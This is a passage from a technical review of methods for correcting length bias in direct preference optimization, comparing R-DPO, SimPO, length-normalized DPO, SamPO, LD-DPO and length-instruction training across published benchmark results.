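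The paper's sample answers show that a judge can prefer an answer even when part of it appears to be made up. Park and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4 preferred the penalized model's answer to the one in the data. In one, the plain DPO model summarized a woman's post about her husband of 17 years as a complaint about a "boyfriend of two years", while the penalized model correctly mentioned a husband and used about a third as many words. In another, a user asked whether anyone can drive a U-Haul truck. The plain DPO model rambled about driver's manuals and plastic packaging, while the penalized model answered in two sentences but stated an apparently invented requirement of 2.5 years' driving experience.

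The paper reports its coefficients inconsistently. For summaries, it gives $\alpha = 0.05$ in the comparison of lengths, 0.2 and 0.5 in the comparison of win rates, and 0.02 and 0.05 in an appendix. If two summaries differ by 10 tokens, the longer one needs a 62% chance of winning to break even at $\alpha = 0.05$, but more than 99% at 0.5. For dialogues, most experiments used 0.005 or 0.01, but the paper lists 0.1 for the run that followed training over time. The direction of the results does not depend on these details, but readers cannot reliably copy the summarization settings from the text.

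### Lower scores in mathematics and coding

Dialogue and summarization require little reasoning. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trains the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 preference pairs and evaluates it on a harder test, MT-Bench. The benchmark has 80 conversations in eight categories, and a judge model scores the answers out of 10.

| Training | Math, coding and reasoning | Other categories | Overall | Mean words |
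|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.30 | 8.74 | 7.45 | 189 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 4.17 | 8.14 | 6.65 | 181 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.53 | 8.33 | 6.53 | 163 |

The larger coefficient lowered the score on math, coding and reasoning by 1.77 points, but on the other categories by only 0.41. We would expect this if the penalty removes intermediate steps that the model needs to reach a correct result. The smaller coefficient's effect is harder to explain this way, because it shortened answers by only eight words on average, yet lowered the score on math, coding and reasoning by 1.13 points.

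Chance may account for part of the loss, because the three categories contain only 30 questions. The same researchers' method for training a model to obey stated length limits also scored lower than DPO on these questions (4.77), even though its answers were longer (275 words). The table is therefore more useful as a sign that the length term may reduce scores on reasoning tasks than as an estimate of how much.

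R-DPO also brought little benefit on AlpacaEval in these experiments. The length-controlled win rate was 13.1% with DPO, 11.3% with R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 13.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Training the model to prefer short answers in general also did not make it follow specific length limits reliably. When prompts stated a maximum number of words, the model trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ still exceeded it 45% of the time.

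Park and colleagues had found no drop in MT-Bench score when they trained Phi-2, another small model, with $\alpha = 0.05$. It scored 6.50, against 6.48 with plain DPO. But its answers were only about 2% shorter, so the penalty had hardly any effect that could have lowered the score.

### Choosing the coefficient

These results suggest that a value of $\alpha$ tuned in one experiment means little in another, and two further studies show this more clearly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compared its own method with R-DPO at coefficients of 0.02 and 0.05. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used R-DPO as a baseline on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators.

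| Experiment | $\alpha$ | Change in mean length relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.005 | −19% |
| Ferrara and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | −16% |
| *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Llama 2 70B | 0.01 | −4% |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* | 0.02 | +2% |
| Park and colleagues, Phi-2 | 0.05 | −2% |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* | 0.05 | −21% |
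| *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Llama 2 70B | 0.1 | −14% |

The smallest coefficient in the table had one of the largest effects, partly because the loss multiplies $\alpha$ by the difference in length within each pair. The same value therefore has a stronger effect on data whose answers differ more in length. The strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of updates also matter, because they determine how close the policy comes to the ideal solution. A developer who already has to tune $\beta$ must therefore tune $\beta$ and $\alpha$ together, and do so again for new data.

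Setting the coefficient too high can ruin the model. When Ferrara and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.02, which earlier work had used, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the starting model's. The length-corrected share of answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, rose to 70%, compared with 62% and 57% for the two DPO models. They interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting, because the annotators liked formatted answers about as much as long ones and the length term did not penalize formatting.

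Milder settings involve a trade-off between length and quality. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, raising R-DPO's $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.05 shortened answers by 23%, but one of the two quality scores fell from 19.2 to 16.1, while the other hardly changed (16.3 to 16.0). The paper's own method corrects for length earlier, in the rewards that decide which answer in a pair wins. Its answers were almost as short as those of R-DPO at 0.05 and scored higher on both measures (18.9 and 19.3). On this evidence, correcting the labels works better than compensating in the loss, although the comparison covers only two values of $\alpha$.

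Ferrara and colleagues prove that the right coefficient cannot be estimated from the preference data when all annotators share the bias. If everyone favours longer answers, the data are equally consistent with length being a real merit and with everyone being biased towards it, because raising the estimated bias and lowering the estimated merit by the same amount leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. The data show how annotators differ, but someone has to decide how much of their shared preference for length the model should adopt.

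Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), makes that decision by taking the starting model as the standard. It has the same form as R-DPO, but the added term is a bias parameter that the algorithm learns together with the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

In this application, $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner and 0 otherwise. A pair of similar lengths therefore contributes as in DPO, and a pair with one much longer answer shifts by $\theta$, however large the difference is. Giving each annotator a separate $\theta$ made little difference to the trained policy. During training, $\theta$ started at 0 and settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.005$ produces a shift of 0.8 when the answers differ by 160 tokens.

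### How much length bias remains

On MultiPref, plain DPO lengthened answers from 289 to 384 tokens for the smaller model and from 310 to 378 for the larger. R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.005$ removed 77% of the increase for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, while BA-DPO removed between 45% and 51%. Removing more of the increase is not necessarily better, since some of the added length may have been useful. The automated judge's scores for the larger models rose almost in step with answer length, so they cannot show whether the shorter answers were better.

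Ferrara and colleagues therefore used a different test. They measured how often the policy's implicit reward agreed with the annotators on new pairs, separately for pairs with one much longer answer and for pairs of similar length. A policy that has learned to favour length should agree more often on the first kind, because the annotators favour length too. With DPO, agreement was higher on the first kind by 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger. With BA-DPO the difference was between 0.00 and 0.05, and with R-DPO it was −0.04 for both models. They conclude that R-DPO overcorrected, replacing a preference for longer answers with a preference for shorter ones.

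The results don't fully support that conclusion. A policy with no preference about length would also predict biased annotators less accurately on pairs where the bias matters, so its difference should be slightly negative too. In another experiment, they planted biases towards certain names in the data and then corrected a policy until it used each group's names about equally often. Even so, its difference in accuracy was −0.05. R-DPO's answers on MultiPref were also slightly longer than the starting model's (311 tokens against 289, and 317 against 310), which doesn't suggest a strong preference for short answers.

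Other evidence points to a remaining bias in the opposite direction. DPO's implicit reward depends on length mainly for answers written by the trained policy, and the length term did not eliminate this dependence. Park and colleagues found that length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on such answers, across policies trained with different values of $\alpha$. Other combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ showed a similar pattern on both datasets.

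However, part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. For text that the policy generates, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum therefore tends to grow with each token, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The percentages don't separate this effect from a real preference for length, and some correlation would probably remain even with a perfect remedy. The length of the policy's generated answers is easier to interpret, and by that measure R-DPO works when the coefficient suits the data.

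### Repeated rounds of DPO

The experiments so far trained each model once on a fixed set of pairs. Many developers run DPO in rounds, using new answers from the latest model each time. This usually improves results, but a length bias can then make answers longer in each round. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, using OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

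In each round, the current model writes two answers to every prompt, and a separate reward model picks the one it scores higher as the winner. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round and also serves as its reference model. Nothing therefore pulls the policy back to its original length. If one round makes answers longer, the next round's reference model already writes longer answers, and the reward model chooses among answers of that length.

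Without a length term, the average answer on AlpacaEval reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with 1,376 for the starting model and about 2,050 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues describe the long answers as full of meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. The model won 57.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after correcting for length.

With the length term, which has the same form and sign as in R-DPO, answers stayed near 2,000 characters (2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 in the three rounds). The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. The raw win rate ended at 50.3%, lower than without the penalty. On MT-Bench, the penalized model scored 7.02, compared with 6.41 for the unpenalized one. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, its win rate was 20.7%, compared with 18.1% for the unpenalized model, but a single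 round of ordinary DPO reached 22.1%.

Liu and colleagues partly chose the length at which answers stabilized. They applied no penalty in the first round because the starting model wrote less than the best models on AlpacaEval, which wrote about 2,000 characters. Answers grew by half in that round, and the penalty, with $\alpha = 0.02$, then kept them at that length. The experiment shows that a length term can stop growth from one round to the next, but not that 2,000 characters is the right length for a reader.

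Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.0% for the starting model to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 65.8% by the end of the third. Almost all of the drop came in the second round, the first to use a penalty. The drop resembles the decline on reasoning tasks in the Llama 2 experiment, but Liu and colleagues report no GSM8K scores for the model trained through the same rounds without a penalty, so the cause may instead be repeated training on chat preferences. Scores on most other tasks with known answers changed little, and truthfulness improved.

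Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that every version of the length term counts only tokens, even though a long answer is not necessarily verbose and a short one can still waste words. They propose training a reward model to score verbosity and replacing the difference in length with the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The rest of the loss would stay the same, but the method would need an additional model, which R-DPO avoids.

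## Averaging the reward over tokens: SimPO and length-normalized DPO

R-DPO corrects for length with a separate term, whose coefficient must be retuned for every dataset. Other methods divide the implicit reward by the number of tokens in the answer. SimPO (simple preference optimization) averages the policy's log-probabilities and needs no reference model. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio between the two models. Both methods remove a bias from the comparison between the preferred and rejected answers, but they do not set a target length.

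### Sums and averages

Suppose a policy gives every token in two answers a probability of 0.5, and one answer has 100 tokens while the other has 200. Their total log-probabilities are −69 and −139, so the longer answer scores lower even though its tokens are just as likely. If the longer answer is the preferred one, training on totals has to raise its typical token probability to 0.71 just to bring the two answers level. The average log-probability per token is −0.69 for both answers, so they start level when the loss compares averages.

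DPO reduces this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. Every implicit reward therefore starts at zero, and length affects it only through the changes that training makes to the model. Methods without a reference model lack this correction, so averaging over tokens matters more for them.

### The SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability as the reward and require the winner to lead by a margin:

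$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad m = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the average log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the difference between the two averages. It is no longer the strength of a KL penalty, because the loss has none. The margin $\gamma$ increases a pair's weight in the gradient, even when the policy already ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.73 when the two averages are equal. It falls to 0.5 when the winner's average is 0.5 higher, which means that its typical token is 65% more probable than the loser's.

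Dividing by length also changes each token's weight. A token in a 100-token answer counts twice as much as one in a 200-token answer, so a long answer no longer dominates an update just because it has more tokens.

Meng and colleagues justify the average by how models generate text. A trained model generates text without a reference model, and beam search, a method that tracks several candidate answers at once, commonly ranks them by average log-probability. DPO's reward often gives a different ranking. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability. The argument applies less directly to ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time without comparing whole answers.

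### The 2024 ablation

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned two of them (Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base) on chat dialogues, and the other two (Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Instruct) were finished chat models. They then tested the Mistral models with one component of the loss removed at a time.

Without length normalization, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base, below DPO's 15.1%, and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct. The models produced long, repetitive text. On training pairs where the preferred response was shorter, the policy gave the rejected response the higher reward, so it had learned little from them. Removing the margin instead did less harm, with win rates of 16.8% on Mistral-Base and 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct.

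The SimPO paper also measures how closely the average log-probability of an answer tracks its length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's figure is similar to the starting model's, so its training seems to have added little preference for length. Some correlation is probably unavoidable, since later tokens in a long answer have more context and are often easier to predict.

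This ablation shows that a method with no reference model needs normalization. It is weaker evidence that DPO needs it, because DPO's reference model gives part of the same protection and the version tested without normalization had no reference model.

### Removing a bias without shortening answers

The abstract of *SimPO* describes the gains as coming without a substantial increase in length. The paper's own measurements on AlpacaEval are less favorable:

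| Starting model | Characters before training | After DPO | After SimPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | 40.3% | 44.7% |

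SimPO doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers, and in three of the four cases its answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's. According to a footnote in the SimPO paper, DPO's answers are of comparable length or slightly shorter, despite DPO's stronger correlation between probability and length. R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four cases. SimPO also lengthened the answers of Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, and raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, the model rose from 36th to 25th place, the best rank of any model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024.

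Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, which they take as evidence against length exploitation. But for Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. The comparison is also a weak test, because it depends largely on whether a model writes more or less than the GPT-4 baseline, whose answers have about 2,050 characters. Mistral-Instruct was the only one of the four models that wrote more than that after SimPO.

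Normalization did not reliably shorten answers compared with the same loss without it. On AlpacaEval, removing normalization made Mistral-Base's answers 25% longer but Mistral-Instruct's 6% shorter. On Arena-Hard, removing it made both models' answers longer.

These results make sense because averaging removes only the effect of length that comes from summing the reward over tokens. It doesn't remove a preference for long answers among the people or models that chose the winners. If the winner is usually the more detailed answer, the policy still learns to add detail and delay the end-of-sequence token.

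SimPO can also make answers too short. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with it on Anthropic's dialogues and got answers averaging only 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide links, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!". With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO's answers still beat the starting model's in 79% of comparisons, compared with 74% for DPO's. On summaries of Reddit posts, where omissions are easier to notice, SimPO's win rate was only 33%.

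### Tuning SimPO

For all four starting models, Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own best $\gamma$ falls outside this range for two of the models, at 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. When they later labeled Llama-3-Instruct's training pairs with a stronger reward model, they used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$. SimPO then reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO on the same pairs, and its answers were 11% shorter.

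The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is easier to interpret than either number alone because it is the target margin between the winner's and loser's average log-probabilities per token. It ranges from 0.12 to 0.8 across these five settings, which means the target for the winner's geometric mean token probability is between 13% and 123% higher than the loser's.

As the target margin $\gamma$ rose, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of winning answers also dropped, and Meng and colleagues warn that too high a margin can make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers, so a policy can reach a large margin by lowering both, as long as the losing answer's falls faster.

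DPO's reference model discourages large departures from the starting model, but SimPO has to rely on a low learning rate and varied training data. In return, it cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. The risk showed up in Llama-3-Instruct after release, when users reported that the SimPO version had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues retrained it at different learning rates:

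| Learning rate | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The setting that scored best on the chat benchmark lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. Gemma-2-9B-it showed no such trade-off at similar learning rates, and the researchers could not explain the difference. DPO, which uses a reference model, also lowered Llama-3-Instruct's mathematics scores, so the lack of a reference model is not the whole problem. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response recovered much of the loss in mathematics but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

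Other groups' results with SimPO vary widely. Lu and colleagues found that it improved Llama-3-Instruct on AlpacaEval far more than DPO did, but left Tulu2-13B, an older chat model, worse than before training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open family of language models, reports results for two of Meng and colleagues' settings. Both lowered the starting model's average benchmark score, from 55.7 to 51.8 and 52.9. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a search over four pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and two dataset sizes produced a gain of 5.2 points on a later Tülu 3 model, about one point less than DPO's gain. SimPO can evidently improve Tülu models, but settings from one experiment cannot be relied on to work in another.

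### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

DPO follows from an explicit objective, whereas Meng and colleagues arrived at SimPO by intuition and experiment. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply part of the missing theory. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

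The rest follows DPO's derivation. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y\mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The resulting loss compares the log-probabilities of the winner and loser without a reference model.

However, these log-probabilities are sums over tokens. Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalization and the margin do not follow from the derivation and that SimPO adds them as practical fixes. The theory thus justifies dropping the reference model, but the version it supports is close to the one that did worst in the ablation. It also suggests that this version produces long answers because a policy can increase its entropy by writing more.

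They then tested whether the same objective works in online reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own new answers instead of fixed pairs. It often failed, even with a length-normalized entropy bonus. Pythia 2.8B learned to exploit the reward model at both learning rates they tried and never beat its starting point, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate ten times higher. Pythia 1B improved at a low learning rate, but it improved just as much without the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that SimPO's fixed dataset and target margin partly serve the purpose of a reference model. This remains a hypothesis because they ran each setting once and tested only one summarization task, but it is a reason for caution about using SimPO's reward outside fixed datasets.

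### Length-normalized DPO

Length-normalized DPO makes a smaller change. It keeps the reference model and divides DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, by the length of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

If the log-probability of every token rises by the same amount, the margin now stays at zero, whatever the lengths of the two answers. No separate $\gamma$ is necessary, because the reference model in effect sets a different margin for each pair. Developers usually choose a $\beta$ of about 5, compared with the 0.1 common in DPO. This $\beta$ multiplies an average over tokens, so for a 250-token answer it amounts to 0.02 per token.

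In an appendix, Meng and colleagues test adding length normalization to DPO directly, which their main ablation does not do. Normalization raised the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's 21.5%, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to the data. Winners tended to be longer than losers in the Mistral-Base pairs but were of similar length in the Mistral-Instruct pairs, so there was little bias to correct. This suggests comparing the lengths of winners and losers in the training pairs before choosing the method.

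*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compares DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO over a wide range of settings. At their best, the three methods scored almost the same. DPO's results dropped sharply from the best run to the top quarter of runs, while those of the normalized methods dropped less. On this evidence, averaging mainly makes a developer with a limited budget more likely to find a good setting.

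The Tülu 3 researchers chose length-normalized DPO after the following comparison, in which every run used the UltraFeedback data:

| Method | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 0.0000005 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 0.0000005 | 3 | 53.4 |
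| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 0.0000005 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 0.0000005 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 0.0000001 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 0.0000005 | 1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO has the best score, but it was tried six times and ordinary DPO only once. With the same learning rate and number of passes as DPO, it never scored more than half a point higher, and at $\beta = 2$ it did far worse. The gain came from training less, which nobody tried with ordinary DPO in this comparison. The table is therefore good evidence for length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$ and one pass, but weak evidence for normalization itself.

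The recipe still spread. The final Tülu 3 models used it, with about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, follows the Tülu 3 recommendation and applies length-normalized DPO to eight open models, with $\beta = 5$ for all but the smallest Olmo model. It also describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalized, which is wrong for standard DPO because it sums log-ratios over tokens rather than averaging them.

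*Limite 1B* describes Violetto, a mathematics model with one billion parameters. In late 2026 its developers ran one pass of length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The preferred solutions came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Both models wrote out their reasoning, which made the solutions long. Because length normalization divides $\beta$ by the number of tokens, $\beta = 5$ amounts to only 0.001 per token for a 5,000-token solution.

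The DPO stage probably made Violetto's answers longer. After it, scores rose on all seven mathematics benchmarks when the limit was about 128,000 tokens, but fell on four of them when the limit was half that. On the competition problems in BeyondAIME, doubling the limit added 2 points before the DPO stage and 14 points after it, as one would expect if many more solutions were reaching the lower limit. The evaluations differed in some technical settings, and the developers did not compare normalized with ordinary DPO. The cause may therefore lie in the training pairs, but dividing by length did not keep the solutions short.

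Normalization also does not prevent DPO from making the winner less likely along with the loser. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that a few tokens account for much of this drop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10. In a 300-token answer, a drop of 10 on one token lowers the average by only 0.03. They therefore add a penalty when the combined probability of winner and loser, each adjusted for length, drifts from its starting value. On this model, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval and 9% on general benchmarks.

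### Sampling or discounting tokens

Two other methods make answers of different lengths comparable without dividing by length. SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and sums the log-ratios of only those tokens. If the answers have 100 and 200 tokens, SamPO compares all 100 tokens of the first with a random 100 of the second. Lu and colleagues prefer this to averaging because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens.

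SamPO is similar to length normalization. On average, a random sample of 100 tokens has the same mean log-ratio as the full answer, so SamPO's expected margin is the length-normalized margin multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. SamPO adds random noise and a scale that depends on the pair. Lu and colleagues also tested an averaged version, multiplied by the mean length of the two answers to keep the scale similar. On Tulu2-13B, it produced answers of 283 tokens and a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 339 tokens and 17.6% for SamPO and 372 tokens and 15.0% for DPO. In this case, averaging shortened answers relative to DPO with little loss of quality as estimated by the judge.

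SamPO helped most on the subset of UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer was always shorter. There, DPO averaged 40.6 over five benchmarks, and its score for following precise instructions fell to 6%. SamPO averaged 49.7 and scored 34% on instructions. In a test with human raters and a 72-billion-parameter model, 78% of SamPO's answers were acceptable, against 72% for DPO. SamPO does not always shorten answers. On Anthropic's dialogues, its answers were less than half as long as DPO's, but its summaries of Reddit posts were longer (70 tokens against 54) and won more often.

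Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, propose LD-DPO, which discounts only the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If $\ell_p$ is the shorter length, LD-DPO replaces an answer's log-probability with

$$\sum_{t \le \ell_p} \log \pi(y^t\mid x) + \alpha \sum_{t > \ell_p} \log \pi(y^t\mid x)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ the extra tokens do not count. If the two answers have 100 and 200 tokens, $\alpha = 0.5$ makes the longer one count as if it had 150. Liu and colleagues report answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's across three model families, with better results on chat and reasoning benchmarks. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO and needed less correction.

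Their theoretical argument is less convincing than these results. It relies on the derivatives of the loss with respect to each answer's probability, which differ enormously when the lengths differ. But training changes the model's parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the probability itself, which cancels the difference. The method does not depend on this argument, because the implicit reward grows with the number of tokens, and that is enough to justify a correction. A more practical concern is that the discount always applies to the end of the longer answer, where a worked solution usually states its result.

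### Total reward or average reward

The main objection to averaging is that it abandons the objective from which DPO derives. In that objective, the reward belongs to the whole answer, and the sum of log-ratios is what the mathematics yields. One can see what averaging does instead by solving the length-normalized reward for the policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

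Here $c(x)$ is the constant for which the probabilities sum to one. The length now multiplies the reward. If $\beta = 5$ and two answers both score 0.1 above $c(x)$, the ideal policy makes a 100-token answer about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and a 200-token answer about 55 times as likely. If both score 0.1 below $c(x)$, their probabilities are divided by the same factors. In each case, ordinary DPO would change both probabilities by the same factor, regardless of length.

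Averaging therefore removes length from the comparison within a pair but makes the optimal policy under the loss depend on it. That policy favors long answers among good ones and short answers among bad ones. Real training stops well short of the optimal policy, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. The effect is another reason that normalized methods don't necessarily produce short answers.

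Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, raise the same objection after an ablation in May 2026. Their method, AttentionPO, is a version of DPO that gives more weight to the tokens on which the model focuses when it judges two answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without length normalization:

| Measure | Without normalization | With normalization |
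|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

Huang and colleagues speculate that the normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token to the detriment of the total. Normalization lowered the three measures that do not correct for length and slightly raised the one that does. This pattern could also arise if answers became shorter without getting worse, since judges tend to favor longer ones.

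The experiment also tested only one model, with a weighted form of DPO, so its result may not apply to ordinary DPO. A mismatch in $\beta$ probably does not explain the drop, because the researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 for the normalized version, which is about right for the 360-token average answer in their training data. SimPO, which also averages, scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard in the same study (54.9% against 54.0%) but lower on MT-Bench (6.51 against 6.73). The objection is mathematically sound, but these experiments do not establish how much the flaw it identifies reduces quality.

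## Training on prompts that state a length limit

A length penalty or an average over tokens applies to every prompt alike, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no single right length. A few sentences, a few paragraphs or a whole document could answer a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. The best length depends on details the request leaves out, such as whether the user will read the answer on a phone or a laptop, or hear it from a voice assistant. A penalty strong enough for one setting would be too strong for another. The researchers therefore put the limit in the prompt, where users and developers can change it each time, and train the model to follow it.

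### Turning preference pairs into length instructions

Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) uses existing preference pairs and needs no new answers or human judgments. Suppose the winner has 200 words and the loser 120. LIFT makes two copies of the pair and adds a sentence to the start of each prompt that sets a maximum number of words. In one copy the limit is 210 words, ten more than the longer answer. Both answers comply, so the 200-word answer still wins. In the other copy the limit is a random number between 120 and 200, say 150. The 200-word answer now exceeds the limit and becomes the loser, even though people preferred it. Even a limit of 199 words would reverse the pair, so the model learns to treat limits as strict.

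If the shorter answer was preferred in the original pair, it stays preferred in both copies. LIFT skips pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words. The model then trains with the ordinary DPO loss on both the original and the new pairs, so its training still includes prompts without a limit.

The reversed pairs force the model to take the limit into account. Let $u$ be the implicit reward of the 200-word answer minus that of the 120-word answer. If the model ignored the limit, $u$ would be the same in both copies, and their combined loss would be

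$$-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u)$$

This is lowest at $u = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A general preference for long or short answers raises it. To get below 1.39, the model has to favor the longer answer when the limit is 210 words and the shorter one when it is 150. A fixed penalty can't produce this behavior, because it shifts $u$ by the same amount for every prompt.

The researchers started from 3,200 pairs of answers in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. In 223 pairs, the answers were too similar in length to use. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and shorter in 1,083. The researchers made two copies of each usable pair, which gave 5,954 new pairs. According to the paper, 1,083 of these are reversed, but under its own rule only pairs with a longer preferred answer can be reversed, so the number should be 1,894.

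By that rule, the shorter answer wins 68% of the new pairs, compared with 36% of the original pairs they came from. The model could therefore just learn to write very little whenever a prompt mentions a limit.

### Benchmarks with a word limit

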